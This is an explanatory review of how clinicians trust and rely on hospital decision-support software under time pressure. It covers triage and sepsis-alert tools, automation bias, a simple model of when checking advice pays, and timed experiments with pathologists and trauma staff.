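# Trust, transparency and clinician reliance on automated decision support in hospitals under time pressure

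## How hospitals use automated decision support, and what trust and reliance mean

Automated decision support is software that gives hospital staff a warning, score, ranking or recommendation about a patient or a resource, and leaves the final decision to a person. Hospitals have had simple forms of it for decades. The early systems ran on fixed rules. For example, a program compared a new prescription with the patient's other drugs and warned of a dangerous combination, or raised an alarm when a measurement crossed a threshold. Wong, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* that such tools could not adapt, and a person often had to settle cases the rules did not cover. Newer systems estimate a patient's risk from patterns in the records of past patients. The latest systems use large language models, programs that read and write ordinary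 text, to suggest diagnoses.

Doctors and nurses receive this software's advice in the middle of other work, often with only minutes to respond. Patients gain nothing from good advice that staff ignore, and they may be harmed when staff follow bad advice. It therefore matters what makes staff rely on a system when time is short, and whether information about the system helps them recognize which advice is worth following. When software ranks people for beds or supplies, administrators are also concerned with whether the ranking matches the priorities the hospital chose.

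### From arrival to a ward bed

An invented patient, a 71-year-old woman, arrives at a crowded emergency department with a fever, a fast pulse and some confusion. Her route is a composite because the tools used in her care come from different hospitals.

A triage nurse sees the patient first. Triage means sorting patients by urgency, and many departments use the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (an immediate threat to life) to 5 (a minor complaint). Senior nurses usually assign the level from judgment and experience, and *Evaluating Large Language Model‐Assisted Emergency Triage* notes that the criteria leave room for two nurses to disagree. *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications* reports that nurses have three to five minutes to weigh the complaint, vital signs and history.

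*AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that helps nurses assign triage levels. It uses the patient's age, sex, way of arrival, vital signs, main complaint and known medical problems to estimate the probability of three outcomes: critical care (admission to intensive care, or death in hospital), emergency surgery, and admission to the hospital. If the probability of critical care or emergency surgery passes a set threshold, the tool recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise, the probability of admission guides the choice among levels 3, 4 and 5. The recommendation appears on the nurse's screen within seconds, with a short explanation, and the nurse may assign a different level. Patients at the most urgent levels go straight to evaluation and those at the least urgent often go to a fast track, while the middle group typically waits longer than either.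 If the nurse leans toward level 3 and the tool recommends level 2, she has perhaps a minute to decide which to assign.

Forty minutes after the patient arrives, the first blood results are in and a sepsis warning appears. Sepsis is a whole-body inflammatory response to infection that damages organs. Early warnings are meant to speed up treatment, especially antibiotics. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* includes antibiotics within one hour of arrival among its measures of whether they do, which leaves the staff twenty minutes to give them.

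Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, studied one such system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), at a 285-bed community hospital in the United States. Nurses and doctors both see its page, but only doctors and other staff with authority to prescribe can order treatment there. They can confirm that the patient has sepsis, dismiss the alert, or pause it until more information comes in. Duke University Hospital instead sent its warnings to the nurses of its rapid response team, who go to patients in trouble anywhere in the building, because an earlier alert had worn out the frontline staff, according to *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, describes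 an alert that calls such a team automatically. This is a borderline case of decision support, because the software calls for help and people decide only what to do once they reach the bed.

The emergency doctor still has to work out whether the patient has an infection and, if so, where it is. The trial record on Syfrah describes a language-model system at Rambam Health Care Campus, a hospital in Israel, that analyzes the patient's electronic record and generates diagnostic and treatment recommendations for physicians. SHAKED, another emergency-department system, combines several language models, and doctors have to open it themselves (Yesil, 2026, *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*). *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) presents a more general assistant inside a hospital's record system, which answers questions from patient data,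 local documents and medical literature. Doctors don't need to override suggestions from such tools because they can leave them unread. The suggestions have no deadline, though the patient may need urgent care. *The 5R's of large language model‐assisted diagnosis*, a guide for hospital doctors, advises them to start with their own diagnostic thinking and to avoid language models in emergencies such as a cardiac arrest.

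Finally, the patient needs a bed. Pennic (2026), in *GE HealthCare Launches CareIntellect for Operations*, reports on software that forecasts a hospital's capacity and bottlenecks 72 hours ahead. Its most likely users are administrators and bed managers, who have hours to act rather than the minutes the triage nurse had. Someone still has to match the patient to a ward, and a manager who disregards the forecast may leave no record like the one left by a dismissed sepsis alert, which makes reliance harder to study at this stage.

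### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Trust is a person's belief that the system will serve their purpose in a situation where they could be harmed or misled. Reliance is what the person does with the output, such as consulting it, following it or letting it change a decision. This distinction comes from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review that drew on aviation, shipping and process control before hospitals had machine learning. In their account, beliefs about a system shape an attitude toward it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action only if circumstances allow. Lee and See use "trust" strictly for the attitude, not the beliefs that shape it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies by Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), uses it for a willingness to accept vulnerability, which is closer to intention. Questionnaires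 about "trust" may therefore measure different things, and they do not measure reliance.

People can trust a system without relying on it. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automatic system and intend to use it, but lack the time to engage it or find that the effort outweighs the benefit. For example, an emergency doctor with nine patients waiting might think highly of the language-model tool but not open it.

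Reliance can also exist without trust. A hospital could require doctors to respond to every sepsis alert by ordering blood cultures and antibiotics, unless they write a justification for not doing so. A doctor who believes an alert is false might still order the treatment if the order takes two clicks and the justification takes five minutes. Some of the clinicians Henry and colleagues interviewed had a similar worry, that regulators would use such systems to standardize care even when the clinician disagreed.

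Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong. Lee and See use older terms for the two failures. Misuse is relying on automation beyond what it can do, and disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped. Clinicians cannot apply the definition of appropriate reliance at the bedside, because they may not learn whether the advice was correct until days later, if ever. They can instead match their trust to what the system is generally able to do, which Lee and See call calibration. Lee and See add two refinements, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability; a doctor with poor resolution trusts an excellent tool and a mediocre one almost equally. Specificity is whether trust applies to particular functions, so that a doctor might trust a sepsis warning for patients with pneumonia but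 doubt it for patients who have just had surgery.

Recent writing sometimes treats calibration and reliance as the same thing. *MDEF-AI*, a 2026 framework for evaluating clinical decision support, describes appropriate reliance as a state in which the clinician's confidence matches the system's actual reliability. But a doctor whose confidence in a tool is well calibrated can still follow a wrong recommendation because she has no time to look for signs that the case is an exception.

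### Errors, alert fatigue and overrides

Automation bias is the tendency to let automated output replace one's own checking and judgment. Health Education England's *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in artificial intelligence (AI)-assisted clinical reasoning*, guidance for health service staff, lists time pressure and a lack of confidence in the task as possible causes. The bias can lead to two kinds of mistake.

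A commission error is acting on wrong advice from the system. Suppose the woman's fast pulse and poor blood results come from a failing heart and the sepsis warning is mistaken. A doctor who gives her large volumes of intravenous fluid because of the warning commits this error and may make her worse. An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no warning. Suppose instead that the woman does have sepsis, but no alert appears and the staff take its absence as reassurance. Health Education England describes the same danger in radiology, where readers under pressure may come to treat the absence of a flag as a sign of low risk. A system's design can make a missing alert especially easy to misread. At clinicians' request, the TREWS developers set the system to alert only after a sign of organ dysfunction, so a patient early in an infection may trigger no alert even when the system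 works as intended.

Both errors are acts or failures to act that a researcher can observe, but automation bias is a claim about the clinician's reasoning. A doctor may examine the patient, think carefully, and still agree with a wrong warning. To attribute her mistake to the software, a researcher needs to know what she would have decided without it.

Alert fatigue, by contrast, is a decline in attention to warnings after many false or unhelpful ones. A low positive predictive value (the share of warnings that turn out to be correct) makes it more likely, as does repetition. The rule-based alert that TREWS replaced kept appearing for patients whose diagnosis was already clear, and one physician complained to Henry and colleagues that it kept prompting for the same blood test every time the chart was opened.

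An override is a clinician's decision to dismiss the system's output or act against it, and it can be right or wrong. A count of overrides alone cannot distinguish a tired doctor who dismisses every alert from a careful one who examines each patient and finds most of the alerts wrong. Some responses, such as pausing a TREWS alert, postpone the choice between following and overriding.

### Four kinds of transparency

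Transparency means giving the people who use or oversee the system information about it. There are at least four kinds of such information, and a hospital can supply any one without the others.

Transparency can cover how developers built and tested a system, including whose records they used, what outcome they trained it to predict, and how they checked the result. The TREWS developers used five years of records from three hospitals. Before launch, a team explained the development and testing to the staff. A doctor who hears this can ask whether those patients resemble her own.

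A model that did well in three hospitals may do worse in a fourth with older patients or a slower laboratory, and staff will only find out if someone tracks how often it is right. Hospitals can estimate this from the confirmations and dismissals that doctors enter, but the estimate is imperfect because a doctor who dismisses an alert can also be wrong.

An explanation shows why the system gave a particular output. On the TREWS page, stars mark the measurements that most affected the alert. The developers chose them by replacing each of the patient's values, one at a time, with the population average and checking how much the predicted risk changed. A star beside the patient's temperature means that the estimate would have been quite different had the temperature been average, not that sepsis caused the fever. The triage tool that Levin and colleagues describe uses a related method, Shapley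 Additive Explanations, which divides a prediction into a contribution from each input. The tool then turns those contributions into a sentence or two for the nurse.

The remaining kind concerns the system's priorities, including which patients it moves forward and which wait longer as a result. In the triage tool, the thresholds largely determine these priorities. If a hospital lowers the probability of critical care that triggers level 2, more patients who are sicker than they look will reach a doctor quickly, and everyone at level 3 will wait longer. The text on the nurse's screen can fully explain a patient's estimated risk without explaining why the threshold is set where it is. Only someone who knows the thresholds and the reasons for them can judge faithful implementation, which means that the system ranks patients according to the hospital's stated priorities.

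These four correspond fairly well to the three grounds for trust that Lee and See identified: performance, process and purpose. Local accuracy concerns performance, development history and explanations concern process, and priorities concern purpose. A clinician can study a system's development and local record when she isn't busy, but an explanation arrives with the output, and reading it takes some of her limited time.

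### Three sources of time pressure

Time pressure means having less time than careful judgment needs. In hospitals it has three sources that often occur together but work differently.

A deadline is a fixed limit, such as the one-hour mark for antibiotics. A doctor can take minutes to check before the deadline without missing the target, but once it passes, the target is missed whatever she does. When a patient is worsening fast, there is no fixed limit. Each minute of delay may do harm, and the harm can increase steeply. The patient's condition also changes while the doctor is deciding, so a score computed from blood drawn an hour ago may be out of date. In a queue, the delay from a careful check mainly affects other people. Spending five more minutes questioning the triage tool's advice about one woman makes everyone behind her wait five minutes longer, including anyone whose illness nobody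 has recognized yet.

How clinicians should respond to advice depends partly on the source of the time pressure. When a deadline is some way off, checking the advice may cause almost no harmful delay. When patients are queuing, checking may be worthwhile for a few of them but take too long to do for all. Health Education England notes that emergency triage leaves little opportunity to examine a system's output critically, and that clinicians there tend to be either strongly for or strongly against such tools.

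### What each kind of evidence can show

Researchers can calculate when checking a system's output is worth the time, given assumptions about the system's accuracy and the consequences of delay. They need to observe clinicians to find out whether they check at those times.

Experiments come closest to establishing cause. Researchers can give the same clinicians cases with and without advice, deliberately make some of the advice wrong, add an explanation or a time limit, and count errors against a known answer. Experiments are less realistic, however, because participants usually judge written cases or stored images and no patient depends on them. Studies of systems in daily use involve real patients and interruptions and can follow reliance over months, but often nobody knows for certain which advice was right. Many also compare periods before and after a hospital introduced the software,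 as Levin and colleagues do with 180 days on each side, so other changes during that time may account for part of any difference.

Records from pandemic surges and computer outages cover conditions that no ethics committee would let researchers create, but hospitals kept them for other purposes, and they seldom include a comparison group. Surveys and interviews record reasons, fears and stated trust, though Strong and colleagues warn that stated trust can differ from observed reliance. They recommend measuring trust, behavior and the correctness of the advice together. A case study can trace how a hospital's decision about who should come first became a particular ranking, and where the ranking departed from that decision, but it cannot show how common such failures are. Regulations set out what developers and hospitals must do. They also contain assumptions about what a clinician can notice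 and correct in the time available, which have to be tested against the other kinds of evidence.

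## The theory of when to check, accept or ignore advice in a hurry

A clinician who receives advice from software can accept it, check it first, or ignore it and decide unaided. Her choice depends partly on how likely she thinks the advice is to be right, an expectation that theories of trust try to explain. It also depends on how much time and effort a check would take and what errors it might catch.

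### How trust comes to match a system's ability

One reason trust often fails to match a system's real ability, according to Lee and See, is that trust and use reinforce each other. Staff who distrust a tool don't use it, so they never see it work and have no reason to change their minds. Those who trust it see it succeed and trust it more, but they may also watch it less closely and miss its occasional faults. Two nurses who start with slightly different opinions of a triage tool could end up with one following nearly every recommendation and the other almost none.

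Trust also changes more slowly than a system's performance. In the industrial experiments that Lee and See review, operators' trust fell over time after a fault and recovered gradually once the fault was gone. A small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large but constant one. Some studies found that trust dropped steeply below a certain level of reliability, but their estimates of that level ranged from 60% to 90%, so a hospital cannot use them to set a minimum accuracy. Operators also tended to work by hand when they trusted themselves more than the automation, and to hand over control when they had little confidence in themselves.

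A later review also titled *Trust in automation* (Hoff and Bashir, 2015) examined 127 studies and sorted the influences on trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust. Situational trust depends on the setting and on the person's state at the time, including workload. Learned trust comes from what the person knows of the particular system. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* explains that the model divides learned trust into what the person knew before using the system and what she learns while using it.

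On her first night in a department, an agency nurse's trust in the triage tool depends on her disposition, the pressures of the shift and what her colleagues have told her about it. Only her colleagues' accounts concern the tool's record, and they may be wrong. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people responded more slowly to warnings after false alarms, but gossip that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted the effect. Time pressure belongs to the situational layer, so the nurse's trust may differ between a quiet morning and a crowded evening even though the software is the same.

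### Advice that is hard to verify

*Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) examines how the task affects automation bias. Most research on this bias had come from fields such as aviation and process control, where the prevailing view was that it occurs only when people multitask. Lyell and Coiera reviewed 40 papers on tasks that people could have done by hand, using automation whose output they could have verified, and rated how complex the verification was. They also found automation bias in single tasks, typically in diagnosis rather than monitoring, and where verification was complex.

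Checking a dose against a table takes one look, but checking a sepsis warning may mean examining the patient, reading her history and considering what else could explain her fever. According to Lyell and Coiera's argument, even a doctor with one patient and no interruptions might rely too heavily on the sepsis warning, because it is hard to check. The evidence for this is suggestive at best, since only six of the 40 papers they reviewed came from health care, and few of the 40 tested whether the bias was statistically significant against a control condition.

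An experiment by the same research group complicates the argument. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) had 120 senior medical students prescribe for invented patients with correct alerts, incorrect alerts or no alerts. Incorrect alerts led to many more errors, but neither interruptions nor more complex cases (17 pieces of information instead of 6) made the bias worse. A longer list of drugs may be a poor test of the theory, though, because it lengthens the whole task, while students still only had to open one drug's reference page to check an alert.

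Overload doesn't explain the students' errors well either. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019), a later analysis of the same experiment, reports that students who missed prescribing errors had experienced lower mental load than those who caught them. The students who missed errors seem to have put in less effort, which raises the question of when a check is worth the effort.

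### A simple model of checking

The following model is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. Checking pays when

c < (1 − p) × d × L

where c is the cost of checking, p the chance that the advice is right, d the chance that a check catches an error if there is one, and L the harm of a missed error. Both c and L have to be in the same unit.

Suppose advice is right 95% of the time (p = 0.95), a check catches 60% of errors (d = 0.6), and each uncaught error causes 100 units of harm (L = 100). In a hundred pieces of advice, five are wrong. Checking all hundred would catch three of the five and prevent 300 units of harm, an average of 3 units per check. A check is therefore worthwhile only if it causes less than 3 units of harm itself.

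The students in the prescribing experiment did no better than a d of 0.6, which may look low for a trained person. Even when they opened the reference page that contradicted a false alert, 45.9% of them still obeyed the alert, which corresponds to a d of about 0.54, and they had no time limit. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera also found that students who resisted false alerts had spent a larger share of their time reading references, and they conclude that checking is a matter of degree.

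*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) builds this into a more formal model. A first look catches the obvious errors with little effort, and each further step takes more effort for what it finds, so a sensible person stops when the effort of the next step would outweigh its likely benefit. The model also includes the effort of redoing the work after an error is found. A doctor who rejects a sepsis diagnosis still has to find out what is wrong with the patient. If that work amounts to 10 units, catching an error saves 90 rather than 100, and the check in the example is worth 2.7.

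A check can also lead a clinician to reject good advice. If that happened in 2% of the cases where the advice was right, and did 50 units of harm each time, the benefit of the original check would fall by 0.95 units, from 3 to 2.05. The check would then barely be worth doing if carrying it out used up 2 units.

### What time pressure changes

Suppose that on a calm shift a minute of the triage nurse's time is worth 1 unit and a check takes two minutes, so c = 2. When the waiting room fills, a minute might be worth 2 units, and c rises to 4. She is also more likely to overlook something, and if d falls to 0.3, the check is worth only 1.5. Shortening the check to one minute would bring c down to 2, which still exceeds 1.5.

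When a patient is worsening fast, delay and missed errors both do more harm. If L doubles to 200, the hurried one-minute check becomes worthwhile again, with a value of 3 units.

The nurse can also ignore the tool, and whether she should depends on how accurate and fast she is without it. The table adds the value of her time to the expected harm from uncaught errors. One clinician working unaided takes three minutes and is right 96% of the time, while the other, an expert, takes half a minute and is right 97% of the time.

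| Response | Calm shift | Busy shift |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the advice unchecked | 5 | 5 |
| Check it first | 4 | 7.5 |
| Decide unaided, slower clinician | 7 | 10 |
| Decide unaided, fast expert | 3.5 | 4 |

The slower clinician does best to check the advice on a calm shift and accept it on a busy one, while the expert does best to ignore it on both. If staff have to open and query the tool, as with the language-model assistants in some emergency departments, that effort is added to checking and accepting (the first two rows), which makes ignoring the tool even more attractive.

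*Beyond AI advice* (2026) reaches a similar result using signal detection theory, which treats a person's ability to tell right advice from wrong separately from her readiness to accept it. When she and the system are about equally accurate, she should favor neither accepting nor rejecting its advice. When the system is more accurate, accepting more of its advice improves her results, even if she is poor at spotting its errors, but when she is more accurate, doing so can make her results worse. Accepting all advice under pressure can therefore be the best policy available. Lee and See mention a related idea, that operators who monitor a system only occasionally may be balancing the effort of looking against the chance of a failure.

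The clinician's choice means little when a recommendation is so complex and opaque that nobody could assess the factors behind it in a reasonable clinical time. Saadeh, Janhonen and colleagues (2025), in *Automation complacency*, call this decision substitution, because the software in effect decides, whatever the vendor calls it. In the model's terms, no check the clinician has time for would have a useful d.

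### When an explanation helps

An explanation can make checking worthwhile only if it lowers c or raises d. For the check with a c of 4 and a value of 3, halving c is enough, and so is raising d to 0.9, which increases the value to 4.5. An explanation that does neither takes time to read and may persuade the clinician that the system is better than it is. If she believes that p is 0.98 when it is 0.95, a check will seem worth only 1.2 units, and she will skip it even when c is 2.

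The same explanation can help with one kind of error and be of little help with another. On the TREWS sepsis page, a star beside the patient's temperature could lower c if someone had mistyped it, because the doctor would know at once where to look. If instead a new medicine, missing from the record, had sped up the patient's pulse, a star beside the pulse would show the doctor which measurement mattered, but she would still have to ask about the medicine.

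In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) use this reasoning to account for many earlier experiments in which explanations did not stop people from accepting wrong answers. They argue that checking the explanation in those experiments took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, checking a written explanation of an answer about a passage requires reading the passage anyway.

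They tested the idea in five studies with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations made no difference in easy mazes, but in hard ones, where the explanations saved more effort, people accepted fewer wrong answers. They accepted fewer still when the explanations were easier to follow or when correct answers earned higher pay, which acts like a larger L. The results fit the theory well. However, anyone can confirm a maze's exit by following a route to it, while a diagnosis of sepsis may stay uncertain for days. It is unclear how many explanations in hospitals make checking that much easier.

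Making advice easier to check may not improve the decision. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) models a rational person who receives advice and then chooses what further information to gather, which takes effort. When there are only two possibilities, such as sepsis or no sepsis, advice never lowers the quality of her decision, given the paper's assumptions about that effort. This guarantee does not hold when there are more possibilities, and making the advice easier to interpret can also reduce quality. The paper's measure of quality leaves out the effort of gathering information, so the person may be better off overall because she saved effort, even though her decision is worse. In a hospital, the doctor saves the effort, but the patient bears the consequences of the worse decision. For instance, an explanation that makes a sepsis warning easy to confirm might lead the doctor to stop investigating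 before considering heart failure.

### Warnings and silence

For a warning, p is the positive predictive value, which depends on how common the condition is as well as on the software. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis. The system warns for 80% of the patients who have sepsis (its sensitivity) and gives no warning for 90% of those who don't (its specificity).

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
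|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No warning | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 warnings are correct, a positive predictive value of 30%. The value is low because there are so many patients without sepsis that the tenth of them who trigger false warnings outnumber the true cases. Staff who know the sensitivity and specificity might expect a much higher value. On a ward where only 10 patients in 1,000 have sepsis, the same software would give 8 true warnings and 99 false ones, so about 7% of its warnings would be correct.

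At five minutes a check, the 135 warnings take over 11 hours of staff time, or about 17 minutes for each true case. That seems worthwhile if staff had missed all of those patients, but they will have recognized some already. If they had recognized 30 of the 40, the warnings would identify only 10 new patients, at more than an hour of checking for each. Where new finds are rarer still, ignoring the warnings may be better than checking them, so alert fatigue could start as a reasonable response to a poor alert. It becomes dangerous when staff keep ignoring warnings after the software improves, or after they move to a ward where more of the warnings are right.

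Of the 865 patients for whom the system gives no warning, 10 have sepsis, or 1.2%, compared with 5% of all patients. The absence of a warning is therefore reassuring on average, but much less so for a patient who already looks ill. Suppose a doctor thinks, before looking at the screen, that her patient has a 40% chance of sepsis. If the system is as accurate for patients like this one as for the rest, the absence of a warning should lower her estimate to about 13%, not 1.2%. If the system tends to miss unusual cases and hers is one, her estimate should stay higher than that.

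Staff can't realistically check every patient without an alert. That would take 72 hours, or more than seven hours per missed case, even if the checks caught every one. They have to choose whom to examine, and the absence of an alert doesn't help them choose.

*MDEF-AI* uses the term "AI omission trust" for the habit of treating a missing alert as evidence that the patient is safe, without considering how many cases the system misses. It argues that the habit grows as staff come to trust the system, and that busy clinicians welcome a reason to stop looking. Some designs make doctors record their own opinion before they see a recommendation, but when there is no recommendation, nothing prompts them to record it. The harm is also hard to trace, since the incident report will show that a doctor missed a diagnosis but not that the software did too. *MDEF-AI* proposes the construct but has not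 yet tested it.

The prescribing experiment offers some related evidence. Students missed 49% of the dangerous prescriptions when they had no alert system and 78% when they had one that did not warn them of the danger. The missing warning may not explain the whole difference, because the system also gave a false alert about another drug in the same case, which could have distracted them. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) also notes reports that automation bias is strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal.

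### Why rarer errors may be harder to catch

As a system improves, each check becomes less valuable. At p = 0.95 the check in the example was worth 3 units. At p = 0.97 it is worth 1.8, so a clinician whose time for the check is valued at 2 units should stop checking. Errors then do an average of 3 units of harm per case, up from 2 when she was checking at p = 0.95. The total loss, counting both harm and her time, falls from 4 units to 3, but patients are worse off. The unchecked system does less harm than the old system did with checks only when p exceeds 0.98.

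The model treats d as fixed, but people may also get worse at catching errors they seldom see. Lee and See describe studies in which operators who had several tasks and highly reliable automation often missed its failures, while operators who only had to monitor it caught almost all of them. Researchers found the same pattern with experienced pilots and with infrequent faults. In a flight simulation, ten minutes of monitoring by hand substantially improved people's detection of later failures, so lack of practice may be part of the problem. Hospital clinicians, too, often have many tasks at once and a system that is usually right. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026) cites findings that automation bias is especially strong in ambiguous or uncommon cases and under time pressure.

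### Predictions and an objection

The theory predicts that a time limit will do the most harm when advice is slow to check, and little when a glance is enough. It predicts that explanations will reduce acceptance of wrong advice only if they make the advice quicker or easier to check. An explanation that increases agreement with right and wrong advice alike is persuasive but does not help people check. Under the theory, clinicians will check more when they know the stakes are higher, and will catch a smaller share of a system's errors as it becomes more accurate. The theory also predicts that wards with different sepsis rates will respond differently to the same warning software, and that staff will miss sepsis more often when a system fails to flag it than they would with no system at all.

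One objection is that clinicians under pressure recognize a pattern and act without calculating anything. Working out whether a check is worthwhile would itself take time they don't have. Lee and See warn that analytic accounts of trust probably overstate what people can work out, and that expert decision makers seldom make conscious calculations or compare every option. They think much of trust comes from feeling and from rules of thumb about the kind of system in use.

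Vasconcelos and colleagues reply in effect that the weighing can be subconscious. A nurse might learn from experience which recommendations deserve a second look, without explicit calculation. But this learning requires feedback, which clinicians may not get, so their habits could suit common errors but not rare ones. Researchers could separate habit from calculation by telling staff that an update has made a system less accurate. People who calculate should start checking more that day, while people who follow habits should change only after they have seen the system fail.

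Recognizing patterns can also make checking more efficient. Suppose something about the patient strikes the nurse as odd in one case out of ten, and the advice is right in 95% of all cases but only 70% of the odd ones. The odd cases then contain 60% of the errors. A check is worth 18 units in an odd case and 1.3 in any other, so even on a busy shift she should check the odd cases and accept the advice in the rest. The strategy fails when the advice is wrong about a patient who looks typical, or when the nurse reads the advice first and no longer notices what was odd.

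## Experiments with time limits

If checking advice takes time, people in a hurry will presumably check it less and follow it more often. Experiments that test this with and without a time limit rarely involve hospital staff, and much of the evidence comes from people solving puzzles online, screening luggage or directing simulated drones.

### A ten-second countdown for pathologists

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 people who work with tissue samples, 25 of them pathologists. Participants estimated the percentage of tumor cells in each of 20 tissue images. Some genetic tests need a minimum percentage of tumor cells and can give a false negative below it. Pathologists usually estimate the percentage by eye because counting takes too long.

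The participants first judged all 20 images without AI assistance. After a two-week break, they judged the same images again, this time with an AI model's estimate on the screen and markings on the cells it had detected. In each round, ten of the images had a 10-second countdown. The estimates came from a working model, and its errors were real rather than simulated. It was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

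| | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error without AI (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Mean error with AI (percentage points) | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Correct judgments overturned by wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Mean error in those 19 cases (percentage points) | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Reliance on the AI (0 to 1) | 0.48 | 0.54 |

Estimates were better with the AI. The countdown also seemed to do less harm when participants had the AI's help, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

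The reliance figures come from a variant of a common measure called weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a pathologist's first estimate is 20%, the AI's estimate is 50%, and her final estimate is 35%. She has moved 15 of the 30 points toward the advice, so its weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it. If she had moved away from the advice, to 14%, the weight would be −0.2.

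Rosbach and colleagues used a version that always stays between 0 and 1. It divides the size of the change by that same amount plus the remaining distance between the final estimate and the advice. The pathologist who moved away to 14% would score 0.14, as if she had relied on the AI a little. A pathologist who ignored the AI but happened to give a different answer two weeks later would also score above 0. The rise from 0.48 to 0.54 is therefore more informative than either figure alone, and it is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.017). It is about as large as the difference in reliance between neighboring experience groups, such as 5 to 10 years and 10 to 15 years, where the more experienced group relied on the AI less.

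*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports almost the same figures, 0.49 and 0.55, but apparently from the same experiment, so it does not independently confirm the result. It adds that participants' confidence in their answers barely changed under the countdown, from 3.65 to 3.63 on a five-point scale, even though they relied more on the AI. The greater reliance may have been sensible, since their unaided estimates were worse when they had to hurry.

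The results on wrong advice are harder to interpret. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate of the percentage of tumor cells as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true figure, because one kind of DNA test needs at least that percentage. In 38 cases, about 7% of all the judgments made with AI, a participant who had been correct alone was wrong after receiving wrong advice. In another 29 cases, participants corrected a wrong judgment after receiving correct advice.

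Such errors can become more severe without becoming more frequent, because their frequency depends only on which side of 25% an estimate falls. Suppose the true figure and the pathologist's first estimate are both 20%, and the AI's estimate is 50%. If she gives the AI's estimate a weight of 0.48, her final estimate is 34.4%. If she gives it a weight of 0.54, her final estimate is 36.2%. Either result counts as one overturned judgment, but the error grows from 14.4 to 16.2 percentage points.

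Rosbach and colleagues suggest that errors were larger under the countdown because participants relied more on the AI, but the average rise in reliance is far too small to explain the difference. The AI's estimate would have to be 140 points away from the participant's for an extra weight of 0.06 to add 8.4 points of error, and the scale only goes up to 100. Either reliance rose much more in these cases than on average, or something else made the errors larger.

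Chance could plausibly explain the difference of 8.4 points. Rosbach and colleagues compared only 19 cases with the countdown and 19 without, and did not test the difference for statistical significance. If the cases are treated as independent, its standard error is about 6.2 points. Four estimates that were each 40 points further off would produce the whole gap. The identical frequencies are not strong evidence either, since 19 cases in 280 are compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 10%.

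Nobody judged the images twice without AI, so it is also unclear how many of the 38 judgments would have changed anyway. Pathologists' estimates of tumor cells vary a good deal, and some of those near 25% would probably have moved to the other side of it on a second look.

### Timed decisions about injured children

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studied faster decisions. The 35 participants were surgeons, emergency and critical care doctors and other trauma staff from six US hospital systems. Each worked through 12 simulated cases based on real injured children and decided, among other things, whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The researchers chose cases in which at least one of these decisions was borderline.

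A recorded voice reported what the ambulance crew and the examining doctor had found, which took about a minute and a half. Participants could answer at any time until 30 seconds after the recording ended. In three cases they had no AI support. In three others, a display collected the findings as the voice reported them and highlighted abnormal ones. In the remaining six, the same display also gave a risk estimate and a recommendation on each decision after the recording ended. The AI was simulated, and the researchers made 3 of its 12 recommendations wrong.

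Without support, 55 to 56% of answers were right, depending on whether participants chose them during the recording or afterward. With the recommendations, 64 to 68% were right. After adjustment for differences between cases and participants, the odds of a right answer were 1.8 times as high with recommendations as with no support (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). The display without recommendations did not clearly improve on no support, but it was not clearly worse than the display with recommendations. Participants took about the same time to decide in all three conditions.

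The recommendations themselves probably did not cause most of the improvement. In about four fifths of the decisions for which a recommendation was due, participants had settled on their final answer before it appeared. Many had already gone on to the next case. The changes they made after seeing a recommendation improved accuracy by only about 3 percentage points. The rest of the gain may have come from the display, the mix of cases or chance.

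Wrong recommendations rarely misled participants. In 31 decisions, participants answered correctly before seeing a wrong recommendation, and they abandoned the right answer in only 2. They answered incorrectly before seeing a right recommendation in 66 decisions, and corrected 15. This looks like appropriate reliance to some extent, since they changed their answers more readily when the advice was right, but they kept the other 51 wrong answers despite correct advice.

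Eighteen participants said they had considered the recommendations, and several valued being made to stop and think. Twelve ignored them, some because they thought the advice lacked nuance and others because they knew nothing about how the system had been trained.

Every condition had a time limit, so the experiment cannot show whether trauma staff would have checked the recommendations more carefully or answered differently with more time. The limit may not have been very tight, since participants ran out of time in only 8 of 816 decisions.

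### Advice before or after a first judgment

The pathologists could see the AI's estimate from the start of the second round, while most of the trauma staff had decided before they saw a recommendation. Experiments with laypeople suggest that this difference matters more when time is short.

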